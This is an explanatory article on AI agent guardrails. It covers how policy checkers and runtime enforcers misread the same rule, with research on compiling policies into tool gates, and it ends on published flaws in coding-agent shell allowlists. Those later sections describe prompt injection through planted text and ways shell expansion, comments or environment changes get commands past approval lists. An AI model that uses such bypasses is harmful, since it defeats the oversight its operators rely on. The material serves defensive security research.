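# When AI guardrail checkers and runtime enforcers read the same rule differently

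## Rules, checkers and enforcers, and how they come to disagree

A guardrail is any component that limits what an AI system may say or do. The simplest guardrails are word filters, which block a message when it contains a listed word. Others limit the actions of AI agents, which are language models with tools that can change files, send email or query a database. The organisation that runs an agent usually has a policy about which of these actions it may take. Most guardrails split the work between a checker and an enforcer. The checker reads a rule and an input and decides whether the rule allows the input. The enforcer then carries out, blocks or changes the action.

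Separating the checker from the enforcer lets an organisation change its rules without changing the programs that do the work, and lets one checker serve many enforcers. But the two programs, often written by different people in different programming languages, must then interpret the same text in the same way. A mismatch occurs when they interpret the same rule or the same input differently. It can let a forbidden action through even when the rule is sound, the checker applies it and the enforcer follows the checker's decision.

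### One rule, from the policy to the database

Suppose an office lets an AI agent clear out dated records it no longer needs. Its written policy for 2026 includes the sentence "Do not delete records dated before 1 June." Staff can follow that as written, but software needs a machine rule, which is a condition that a program can evaluate: if the requested action is a deletion and the record's date is earlier than 1 June 2026, deny it; otherwise allow it. Whoever writes the rule has to settle points the policy leaves open, such as whether the date is the day the record was created or the day printed on it, and whether moving a record to a bin that later empties itself counts as deleting.

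A language model on its own only writes text. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the program that turns the model's replies into actions the harness. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any tools it names, sends back the results, and repeats this until the work is done. A tool call is the model's request to run a named function with given arguments. In the office example, the call names a deletion function and passes it a date. Joshi treats the model as untrusted, so its reply is "a request, not a decision", and puts a permission layer between the reply and the tool.

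For that to work, something has to stop the tool call and send it for a decision. The place where this happens is called an interception point. One common kind is a hook, a program that the user configures to run at a fixed moment, such as just before any tool runs. Another is a gateway, a service that requests pass through on their way to somewhere else. Some gateways sit between the harness and the companies that serve models, and handle prompts and replies. Others sit between the harness and its tools, and handle tool calls. Tool gateways often use MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tool servers. A network proxy, which forwards traffic to other machines and can refuse to forward it, sits further out.

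What the checker reads depends on where the action is intercepted. A hook in front of the deletion function receives a function name and a date. A proxy in front of the database receives a network request, and the same deletion may look much like any other query there. An action's surface form is its wording, as distinct from its effect, and one action can have many.

The checker can be a few lines of code inside the harness, a policy decision point, or a guard model. A policy decision point is a separate service that receives a description of a proposed action and answers allow or deny. It decides from the description alone, so if the harness describes the deletion wrongly, the decision applies to a different deletion from the one proposed. A guard model is a language model or smaller classifier that judges whether a text or an action breaks a policy. It works from learned patterns, so its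 developers can't point to a line of code that determines how it interprets a date.

The enforcer is often a chain of programs. In the office, the harness holds the call until it has a verdict. Then a tool server passes the date to a database, which deletes the records. The harness does the blocking, but how the database interprets the date determines which records are deleted. Joshi's harness also has a sandbox, an operating-system profile that limits what a command can reach. The harness's permission layer works from the text of a command, while the sandbox works from the file paths and operations the command produces when it runs.

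### Misses and false blocks

Let *x* be an input such as a tool call. Let *c(x)* be the action that the checker takes *x* to mean, and *e(x)* the action that the enforcer would perform if it received *x*. The policy sorts actions into allowed and forbidden. Assume for now that the checker applies the policy perfectly to its own reading, so it passes *x* exactly when the policy allows *c(x)*. That leaves four cases.

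| | Policy allows *e(x)* | Policy forbids *e(x)* |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy allows *c(x)*** | Correct pass | Miss |
| **Policy forbids *c(x)*** | False block | Correct block |

A miss occurs when a forbidden action takes place after the checker approved it, and a false block occurs when the checker stops an action that the policy permits. To prevent every miss, it is enough that whenever the policy allows *c(x)*, it also allows *e(x)*, even if the two are not equal for every input. A checker that refuses everything meets that condition but also blocks all legitimate work, so a miss rate means little without the false-block rate.

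Now suppose the office's checker reads dates day-first, as in Britain, and its database reads them month-first, as in the United States. The agent issues a call to delete the records dated 03/07/2026. The checker reads the date as 3 July, which is after the cut-off, and allows the call. The database reads it as 7 March and deletes records that the policy protects, so the checker's decision is a miss. If the date in the call is 07/03/2026 instead, the checker reads it as 7 March and blocks the call. This is a false block, because the database would have deleted only the records of 3 July, which the policy allows.

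A parser is the part of a program that turns text into a structure the program can use. A parser differential is a mismatch that arises when two programs parse the same text into different structures. The date example is a small case that shows why such faults are hard to find, since each program correctly follows a common convention and would pass any test its own developers wrote. Ali and Smith's *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* describes parser differentials as bugs that come from the interaction of components which "may individually appear bug-free".

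The two programs can also read an input differently and reach the same verdict. The checker reads 04/03/2026 as 4 March and the database reads it as 3 April, but the policy protects both dates. They read 07/08/2026 as 7 August and 8 July, and the policy protects neither, so the deletion goes ahead. Nothing has gone wrong by the definitions above, but the office has lost a different day's records from the ones its checker approved. If somebody later moves the cut-off to 1 August, 07/08/2026 becomes a miss, even though neither program has changed.

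Such cases are common. Of the date strings for 2026, 144 are valid under both conventions, and 12 of those, such as 05/05/2026, mean the same day either way. Under the 1 June rule, 35 of the other 132 lead to misses, 35 lead to false blocks, and 62 lead to the same verdict despite the different readings. Differential testing involves giving the same input to systems that should behave alike and comparing the results. Every such test needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether an observed result is correct. An oracle that compares only verdicts would find 70 of the 132 differences in reading.

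A further 221 strings, such as 25/07/2026, are valid dates for the checker but invalid when read month-first. A strict database would stop with an error, but a lenient one might swap the numbers. The two programs would then agree about 25 July but disagree about 3 July, and an engineer who tried the system late in the month would conclude that it works. The office could avoid this with a canonical form, a single agreed representation, such as year-month-day, into which a program converts all equivalent inputs before making a decision.

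### The problem before AI agents

The demand that a system check every action is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* for designers of shared computers. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, including complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and scepticism about any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

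The office's checker examines every deletion, which satisfies complete mediation, but the office still loses its records from 7 March. Complete mediation requires a check on each access, on the assumption that the check and the access concern the same object.

Another principle on the list, fail-safe defaults, helps to explain which errors people notice. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system deny access unless it finds a reason to permit it. A mistake in such a system tends to refuse something legitimate, which users soon notice. If a system instead permits access unless it finds a reason to refuse, its mistakes tend to let through something it should have blocked, and may go unnoticed in normal use. False blocks are easier to notice than misses for the same reason, since an employee whose deletion fails will ask why, but nobody has a reason to check a deletion that succeeds.

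The problem of two systems interpreting the same input differently became apparent with network monitors, which watch traffic between other machines for signs of an attack. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued that a passive monitor cannot reliably predict how the receiving machine will process the traffic. They also argued that such a monitor is inherently fail-open, because the network keeps running when the monitor stops.

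Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes a closer ancestor of the agent guardrail, a sandbox for ordinary Unix programs called Janus. Janus's checker and enforcer were separate programs. When an application tried to open a file, a module inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, paused the application and notified a policy engine that ran outside the kernel. The engine collected the details of the request, checked them against a policy file, and sent back a decision. The module then either let the kernel carry out the request or returned an error to the application.

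Garfinkel sorted the problems found over several rewrites of Janus into five categories: replicating the operating system's behaviour incorrectly, overlooking indirect paths to a resource, allowing race conditions between the check and the action, supporting a badly chosen subset of a complex interface, and causing side effects by refusing requests. In one error of the first kind, Janus kept its own copy of some operating-system state. When that copy went out of date, Janus could approve a request that its policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and other people had looked it over, but the error lasted several years until a rewrite. The fix was to ask the kernel for the current state.

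Researchers then developed a theory of the problem, called language-theoretic security. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) treated a program's inputs as a formal language, with a grammar that determines which inputs are valid and how they break into parts. They required components that exchange messages to interpret them identically. They wrote the failure of this requirement as *D(E(M))* ≠ *M*, where a sender encodes a message *M* and the receiver decodes something else. The inequality *c(x)* ≠ *e(x)* describes the same failure between two receivers of one message. Their main example was the digital certificate used to verify a website's identity. The authority that signed a certificate and the browser that relied on it could parse it differently, so the browser could accept an identity that the authority had not vouched for.

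For simple formats, a program can in principle compare the two parsers and report whether they always agree. Sassaman and colleagues cite a limit at the deterministic context-free languages, which are roughly those that a machine with one stack of memory can process without guessing. Beyond that limit the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it correctly for every pair of grammars. Many everyday formats are beyond the limit, because any format in which one field gives the length of another needs a more powerful kind of grammar.

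Sassaman and colleagues did not consider it viable to protect a weak program with a monitor that imitates its input handling, because the monitor has to match the program's computation and checking the match may be undecidable. Many AI guardrails have this design. However, their conclusion is broader than the theorem behind it, which rules out only a general method for all pairs of complex grammars. A proof may still be possible for one particular pair or for a restricted format, and a short list is enough to handle the 144 ambiguous dates above. The argument also applies less strongly to a checker that receives the enforcer's own parsed result, because that checker has nothing to imitate.

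Ali and Smith later collected 18 examples of parser differentials, the earliest from 2000, and traced their causes. Some came from programming errors. In one, an Android phone used one program to verify an app's archive and another to unpack it. The verifying program read a length field as a signed number, which can be negative, so it could examine one set of bytes while the other program unpacked a different set. Reading the length as an unsigned number removes the difference. Others came from ambiguous specifications, software design, or the way a program displayed data to its user. The survey also found that parser differentials can occur with invalid input, because in some cases both programs accepted an invalid input and interpreted it differently.

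### Where the disagreement enters

In the date example, the fault lies in how the input is read, but a guardrail can also go wrong before or after that step. The first errors can arise when someone translates the policy into a machine rule. The definitions above assumed that the checker applies the policy perfectly, but in practice it applies someone's translation of it. If the rule's author wrote "earlier than 1 July" by mistake, the checker and the database could agree about every date and the office would still get wrong verdicts. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that a user who must translate an idea of what needs protection into a radically different specification language "will make errors".

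A checker and an enforcer can also disagree because they read the same input differently, which is known as a parser differential. Joshi's catalogue of 30 design decisions in agent harnesses sorts failures by cause into six classes. One class, "two readers", covers two components that read one thing differently, and it appears in 11 of the 30 decisions. The catalogue comes largely from one person's work on one harness, and Joshi calls the classes a reading aid, so the count can help show where to look for such failures but is weak evidence of how often they occur in use.

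Even when the checker and enforcer parse an input identically, the names in it can refer to something else after approval. The enforcer looks up a file path, web address or software package name later than the checker did. If the target changes in between, *c(x)* was correct when the checker computed it, but *e(x)* is a different action. This is the race condition in Garfinkel's list, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use error. When a system remembers approvals, the interval between check and use grows from a fraction of a second to days or months.

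Some actions never reach the checker. The office may put its hook in front of the deletion function and forget that the agent can also overwrite a record or run a general-purpose script that deletes it. In these cases *e(x)* happens, but the checker never computes *c(x)*. Garfinkel's indirect paths are examples, as is another of Joshi's classes, the "unlisted path". An unlisted path is an exit, caller, tool or setting that is missing from every list, so no rule covers it. This class appears in seven of the 30 decisions.

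Finally, the checker may receive the request and give no usable verdict, because it crashes, runs out of time or returns something the enforcer cannot interpret. A fail-open enforcer then lets the action proceed by default, which risks a miss. A fail-closed enforcer refuses it, which risks a false block and can halt ordinary work whenever the checker is down. If the checker is a person, the request may wait for an answer. Joshi describes a scheduled task that asks for approval when nobody is there to answer, and proposes that the harness refuse such a request at once and state that nobody was present.

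## Turning a written policy into rules a machine can enforce

The office's rule about 1 June was easy to write because the policy sentence named one action and one date. Real policies can be hundreds of lines long, and some clauses make exceptions to others. Several studies of policy enforcement use τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a retailer. The agent receives a written policy, talks to a simulated customer, and uses tools that look up and change records. Many of the airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. To enforce the policy, researchers put a gate in front of the tools. The gate is a program that checks each proposed call and blocks it if a rule forbids it, so it is both a checker and an enforcer.

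An engineer can write a gate's rules by hand, but someone then has to update them when the policy changes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) instead has a language model draft the rules from the policy text, and measures how often the drafts are defective.

### From a sentence to a rule

A NOMOS rule has five parts: an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. The type is either a prohibition, which blocks the guarded tools while the condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks them until the condition becomes true. If the gate has no record of a fact, such as the customer's confirmation, a precondition that requires it keeps the tool blocked, while a prohibition that depends on it lets the call through without warning. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

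The compiler works in four passes. The parse pass splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from. In the extract pass, a language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. Each rule must consist of "block when" and a condition from a fixed list, and ordinary code then determines whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some blocked the case that the policy permitted. Because the model's output varies from run to run, the compiler repeats the extraction five times and keeps only the rules that most runs produce.

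The resolve pass, which uses no language model, checks each candidate rule against the published descriptions of the tools and repairs or rejects any that cannot work. The materialize pass writes out the surviving rules with a report of every repair and rejection. People still have to prepare the list of conditions, the code that evaluates each condition, a table of the tools that can satisfy it, and a table of the arguments it reads.

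### Rules that cannot work

The retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated. Under that rule, no conversation could have got past its first step. The resolve pass fixed the rule by removing the two lookup tools from the guarded list.

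The airline's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any action that updates the booking database. Some candidate rules also applied this to eight read-only tools, so a customer would have had to approve checking a flight's status. The repair limits confirmation rules to tools that change data. Other candidate rules had conditions that read an argument their tool does not accept. Five, for example, attached a clause about insurance to the tool for changing flights. Such a condition can never evaluate properly, and in these two domains the rule would have permanently blocked the tool.

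Yu and colleagues counted the structural defects in both domains:

| Defect in the candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument its tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Needs a tool that the domain does not have | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
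| **Total repaired or rejected** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |

Only 10 of the 79 airline candidates and 5 of the 53 retail candidates became rules in the finished gate. These figures understate the model's performance, because most of the other candidates were duplicates from the five repeated extractions. The compiler merged 42 duplicates for the airline and 45 for the retailer.

Switching off the checks gives a better measure of their effect. When Yu and colleagues compiled a fixed pool of candidates without any checks, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. Using a stronger model to draft the rules did not solve the problem. A frontier model produced 91 airline candidates, six of which read an argument that their tool lacked. One of its finished rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer authenticated, although the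 airline has no authentication tool. The gate, which reruns some of the checks when it loads a rule file, dropped that rule.

The checks mostly test rules one at a time, so two rules can each pass and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

A missing argument can also make a rule too weak. Yu and colleagues found this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions planted in the material an agent reads can redirect it. One rule prohibited calls involving unknown recipients and checked an argument called "recipient". The compiler attached it to tools that have no such argument, including an email tool whose argument is called "recipients", so the condition was always false and the rule never blocked anything. In the workplace-chat tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through calls that the rule should have stopped. An extra check at compile time now replaces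 the condition with a broader one that reads the arguments the tool does have. After this repair, none of the 105 attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The broader condition rejects any channel, person or link that the user did not name, and ordinary chat work often involves ones that the agent finds by reading.

### Rules that work but mean something else

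A rule can pass every structural check and still contradict the policy clause it came from. For example, a phone company's policy was to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". NOMOS compiled this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught the error with a replay test. They took recorded conversations in which an ungated agent had completed its task and computed which of its calls the new rules would have refused. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition guarded the tool that resumes a customer's phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful protection, so the right repair is to detach the rule from the payment tool.

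The test flags any pairing of a rule and a tool that reaches a 90% refusal rate. No airline or retail pairing reached that rate, although one refused five of six bookings. A high rate is a reason to review the rule, but it doesn't prove an error, since an agent can complete a task while breaking the policy.

Replay finds rules that refuse too much but cannot flag rules that refuse too little. NOMOS produced a rule that refused too little for AgentDojo's travel tasks. The clause allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the account holder had requested its title and participants, but the compiled condition checked only whether the user had asked for some change. In one run, the user had asked the agent to send an email, which satisfied the condition, and the gate let the agent create a hotel event that came from planted text. Another compilation of the same policy with the same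 model produced a stricter condition that checks the title and refuses this call, so the gap depended on chance variation in the model's output.

An airline rule had the opposite fault. The policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, and NOMOS turned this into a prohibition on the tool that updates flights. But the airline also uses that tool to change the cabin, which another clause permits even for basic economy, so the rule blocked legitimate upgrades. Yu and colleagues had written a separate set of reference rules by hand, and in a replay these refused all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused. The comparison did not reveal the error because whoever wrote the reference rule had interpreted the sentence the same way as the model. The researchers found the false blocks only when they gave a second language model the full policy and checked its objections against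 the records.

Finding errors like these requires comparing the rule with the text it came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) make that comparison part of their method in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their system, FORGE, uses policies written in Datalog, a logic language. One rule, `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`, denies action *a* if it sends something to an outsider, depends on untrusted input, and carries sensitive data. A language model can draft such rules from a written policy, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation has no formal guarantee.

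They therefore validate the draft in two ways. A coverage check tests whether each requirement in the text has at least one rule, which should expose omitted clauses. A faithfulness check tests whether each rule has a basis in the text, which should expose inventions and reversals such as the payment rule. Yu and colleagues describe the same process as manual review combined with checks for coverage and entailment, meaning that the rule follows from its source clause. FORGE's policies also allow static analysis for contradictory or redundant rules, much as policies in the Cedar language do. NOMOS's structural checks are narrower because they don't compare the rules with the policy text, but they run in milliseconds and give the same answer every time. Nobody yet knows which approach catches more errors, because Palumbo and colleagues give no error rates for their translations.

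### Errors in the facts that a rule uses

Even a correct rule gives the wrong verdict if its facts are wrong. FORGE guarantees enforcement only if it intercepts every relevant action and its facts describe events accurately. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so the effect of a missing fact depends on how the rule uses it. If the record of an approval is missing, a rule that denies unapproved calls produces a false block. If nobody has marked a document as untrusted, the rule quoted above does not apply to an email based on it, which may cause a miss. Some facts also depend on interpreting what people say, such as the customer's stated reason for cancelling in one of FORGE's airline rules.

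*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) relies much more on a language model for facts. It learns its rules during use, from feedback on whether the guardrail should have allowed or refused earlier actions, rather than from a policy document. A language model, acting as a parser, converts each action into a record with eight fields, such as the actor, the data, the recipient and the purpose, and fills each field from a fixed vocabulary. The rules are conditions on those values. For example, a rule can require the guardrail to refuse to send confidential data to an external recipient. A second language model proposes changes to the rules, and an ordinary program accepts a change only if the rules are well formed and no two of them give opposite verdicts on the same record.

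Nguyen and colleagues state that the parser can make errors and that their guarantees apply only after parsing. If the parser labels a confidential file as public, the rule about confidential data does not apply, and the guardrail will make the same mistake every time it receives that record. The conflict checker can't detect this error because the rules themselves are consistent.

A more subtle problem arises when the parser follows its instructions and enters "unknown" for a field the text does not determine. VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, so a rule that allows a message if the recipient's affiliation is not "external" also allows it when the affiliation is "unknown". To prevent this, the rule has to exclude "unknown" as well.

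Checking the rules is still worthwhile. In a test that mixed three safety benchmarks, VEPA scored about 0.86 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to allowing and refusing. Removing the check for form and conflicts lowered the score by 0.13. VEPA also doesn't apply a new rule until it has enough supporting evidence, which means at least 13 matching examples if none contradict the rule. Letting rules act immediately lowered the score by only 0.03.

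### Instructions that ask for more than the task needs

An accurate translation can still produce a bad rule if the original text calls for more permissions than the task needs. Coding agents often read instruction files, stored with a project, that explain how to build and test the code. Such a file may also contain an unrelated instruction, such as one to upload project files to an outside server. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs the permissions these files request.

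A language model translates the instruction file into a list of permissions, each naming an operation and a resource, such as reading a specific file or connecting to a specific server. Aletheia then runs the agent on a task in a sandbox that grants the whole list. It repeats the run once for each permission, removing that permission and leaving the instruction file unchanged. If the agent's code passes the same tests with and without a permission, the task did not need it, and Aletheia flags the instruction file as suspicious.

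The comparison is valid only if removing the permission reduced the agent's access. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if another permission covers the whole folder, so Aletheia compares what the two sandboxes allow before reaching a result.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and 3 of 85 benign ones. However, Shi and colleagues used one model and one task, renaming a function without changing what it did. A permission that the agent needs for another job, such as publishing a release, would look unnecessary in that test. The method also depends on the initial translation. If the model leaves a permission off the list, Aletheia never tests it, although Shi and colleagues do check the translation for omissions.

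NOMOS, FORGE and VEPA check whether a rule can work, matches its source or conflicts with another rule. A clear instruction to upload files could pass all of these checks, so they would not answer the question Aletheia addresses.

### Why some gates improve results and others do not

Using the compiled rules, NOMOS cut the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. To avoid grading the compiled rules against themselves, Yu and colleagues counted violations with their hand-written reference rules, which cover 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses. The size of the drop depends partly on how one reads a clause in both policies that requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The reference rules require a new "yes" for each change, but one could also accept a single "yes" for several changes announced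 together. Under that looser reading, the violation rates without a gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the retailer, and the gate still lowers them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

These rates cover only the calls that went through. The airline agent made 353 changes without the gate and 116 with it, and the gate refused 226 attempts. Most of the remaining violations involved clauses or tools that the compiled rules did not cover. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

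Fewer violations did not always mean more completed tasks. The airline agent's success rate on single attempts rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance, but its gains in completing a task on every one of two, three or four attempts were statistically significant. The retail agent's success rate barely changed.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a similar gain with four hand-written gates for the airline tasks. Each gate is a short function that examines the proposed call and the current database. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs per condition, and a repeat with 750 runs per condition found almost the same improvement. With the newer GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in an experiment that was not repeated.

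Nearly all of the gain with GPT-4o mini came from the gate that checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution and found that all 161 of that gate's blocks were correct. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct, so rules written by hand can still mistranslate the policy. In a small retail trial, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a coding error that blocked corrected calls the retailer's tools would have accepted. Those tools already reject many forbidden calls, so the gates had little to add.

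Palumbo and colleagues saw the same contrast between the domains. FORGE raised average success across three agent models from 74.7% to 81.5% in airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, also put gates in front of the τ²-bench tools and found no significant effect in either domain. NOMOS and the hand-written gates evaluate fixed conditions against recorded facts, whereas Im's gates used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge whether the evidence supported a proposed change. The model received a digest of the conversation containing the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, or only eight messages if the total was too long.

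That digest left out facts that the model needed. In one retail run, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, past the point where the digest cut it off. The model repeatedly rejected a legitimate change because it saw no confirmation that the order was pending. In another run, the digest omitted the customer's authentication, and the agent gave up on a valid cancellation and return. This problem was likelier to affect retail, where 59.4% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% for the airline. Im confirmed the cause in these two runs but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains or rerun the experiment with a corrected digest.

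Using a language model is probably not the main reason for the null result. Yu and colleagues built a model-based checker that read the whole conversation. With it, the agent completed 47.2% of the airline tasks, against 47.6% with the compiled rules, though the runs took 74% longer on average. When the researchers switched the checker to a model running on their own machines, the agent completed 16.0% of tasks on all five attempts, half the figure for the compiled rules. Such a checker can evidently match fixed rules on task success, but only with a good enough model and the full conversation.

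Im's gates also handled rejections differently. In the mildest of three settings, the gate recorded the rejection and let the change go ahead. In the middle setting, the agent got up to two chances to revise, and its last attempt went through even if the gate rejected it. Only the strictest setting blocked the change, and it also ended the conversation. NOMOS and the hand-written gates block every call they reject, return the reason, and let the agent try another way to finish the task. A false block therefore does less damage with these gates than in Im's strictest setting, where it ends the task.

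The studies also counted different things. Im's main measure was the premature commitment, a database change in a task whose reference solution makes none. This excludes forbidden changes in tasks that also call for a permitted one, and correct changes made without confirmation. Missing confirmations accounted for 61% of the calls that NOMOS refused in the airline tasks, so Im's measure excludes much of what that gate prevents. The measure also left little room for improvement in retail, where only 2 of 240 conversations without gates contained a premature commitment, compared with 58 of 300 in airline.

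With so few events, only a large effect would have been statistically significant. Im compared the strictest setting with no gates, separately for each domain and agent model, and corrected for making eight comparisons. For the airline with GPT-4.1 mini, the agent committed prematurely only without the gates in 11 pairs of runs and only with them in 4. That difference suggests a benefit but could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues made no such correction for their task-success results, so their threshold for significance was easier to reach. Im's result is good evidence against the gates tested, especially in retail, but weak evidence against gates in general.

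How a team scores its agent can matter as much as how it builds the gate. Im scored all 2,160 conversations in two ways. The benchmark's own method compared the final database with a reference, and a language model judged the transcript. The two methods agreed on only 56.2% of conversations, although the model gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases. Human reviewers confirmed 11 premature commitments in a sample of 120 conversations, and the model had passed all 11. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of them. When it also received the policy text, as some guard models do, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the reviewers had judged fully correct.

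## Command approval lists and the shell that runs the commands

The gates for airline and retail tools could check a booking number or an order's status because each tool call had named arguments. Coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's computer, also have a tool whose only argument is a line of text. The harness passes that line to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs. An agent can use the shell to run tests and search files, but also to delete a folder or upload a password. Any rule about what the agent may do through this tool has to apply to the text of the command.

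Approving every command is tedious, so most coding agents keep an approval list, or allowlist, of commands that can run without the developer's approval each time. A checker compares each proposed command with the list and any deny rules, then returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". The list typically starts with programs that only display information, and it grows when the developer answers a request with "always allow".

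Agents compare commands with their approval lists in different ways. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the checkers of eight coding agents. Roo Code's checker splits the command into words and compares the opening words with its list. Cline's uses text patterns, and Continue's uses a hand-written parser. The other five use versions of tree-sitter, a library that parses a command into a tree.

The source-code study *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes one of those five, OpenCode, in more detail. When a developer chooses "always allow", OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries, written by a language model, to decide how many words of the command the permission covers. For example, approving one Git commit covers later commits but not all Git commands. OpenCode also works out which files a command's arguments refer to, and asks for approval if any are outside the project.

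No matter how the checker reads a command, all eight agents then pass the original text to a shell, which parses it again. In the earlier notation, the checker computes *c(x)* from the text, and the shell and the programs it starts determine *e(x)*.

### What the shell does with the text

The shell first divides the line into words and operators. An operator can join two commands or send a command's output to a file. Quotation marks affect where a word ends, and the shell ignores anything it recognises as a comment.

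Next, the shell performs expansion, replacing variable names with their values, wildcards with the names of matching files, and embedded commands with their output. The result can contain more words than the original line. The shell then looks up the command's name, which may refer to a program on disk, a function defined earlier, or a built-in command that the shell runs itself. If the shell starts a program, that program interprets its arguments by its own conventions and may also read a configuration file.

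A checker that compares a command with a list works on the text of the line before the shell processes it. Its developers can correct mistakes in how it handles quotation marks, but the text alone doesn't contain the values of variables, the names of the files in the current folder or the choice of shell. All of these affect what the command does, so the same line can do different things on two computers.

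GitLab's *OpenClaw's POSIX node system.run safe-bin allowlist could be widened by shell expansion* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenClaw checked a command before the shell expanded it and approved a value that looked like one harmless argument. The shell could then expand that value into several words, and the program could treat one of them as the name of a file to open.

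A checker that predicted the shell perfectly could still misjudge the programs that the shell starts. Many programs known for displaying information can also write files or start other programs when given certain arguments. OSV's *CVE-2026-29783* reports that in GitHub's Copilot CLI, commands that appeared to use only read-only programs could trigger writes, even in modes where writes require the user's approval. Li took 55 such cases from the programs' manuals, and each checker allowed between 9 and 47 of them.

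Such gaps are widespread. The security company Adversa AI found them in every agent it surveyed except Continue, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Li later found eight agents at fault, including Continue. Li also ran those eight with two frontier models. All 16 combinations of agent and model produced effects that the test policy prohibited, and 14 did so under rules that Li had configured to restrict the agent.

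### Published flaws

Software vendors disclose security flaws in advisories. Many flaws receive a number in the public CVE catalogue, and flaws in GitHub's advisory database have a GHSA number. The severity scores below use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10.

| Agent and record | Checker's reading | What the shell did | Severity | Published | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
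| Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 | Certain built-ins needed neither a place on the list nor approval | Ran built-ins that changed settings used by trusted commands | 7.2, high | 14 January 2026 | 2.3 |
| OpenClaw, GHSA-9q2p-vc84-2rwm | A comment contained a further command to trust | Ignored the comment | 5.0, medium | 9 March 2026 | 2026.3.7 |
| OpenClaw, GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79 | A value was one harmless argument | Expanded the value into several words, which could include a file name | 8.3, high | 2 July 2026 | 2026.5.18 |
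| Mistral Vibe, CVE-2026-109429 | The line contained one permitted command | Also ran a command stored in a variable's value | 8.8, high | 13–16 October 2026 | 2.25.4 |

The Cursor flaw involved more than one command. NIST's *CVE-2026-22708* describes a mode in which Cursor's agent automatically runs commands on an approved list. An attacker could plant instructions in material the agent read to make it change environment variables, which are named settings that programs inherit from the shell. A command the developer had approved might then produce a different result, even though its text was the same. A checker that checks each command separately will miss this unless it also tracks what earlier commands changed.

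Mistral Vibe's checker already used tree-sitter, so parsing a command into a tree does not by itself solve the problem. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the parser treated a variable's value as quoted text, and the checker approved the permitted command that followed it. When the shell, Bash, expanded the variable, it also executed a harmful command inside the value. The checker missed this command because the tree represented the line before expansion. Cornelißen also reports that a faulty text pattern in Roo Code removed part of the command before the check.

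In the March flaw, OpenClaw's checker found more commands in a line than the shell would run. GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026) traces the problem to "always allow" decisions. When OpenClaw saved such a decision, it could also save a command from a comment that the shell had ignored, and it would then allow that command in future. Finding extra commands was dangerous because OpenClaw used the analysis to grant permissions. If it had used the analysis only to refuse commands, the error would have been a cautious one. The fix makes the analysis stop where a comment begins.

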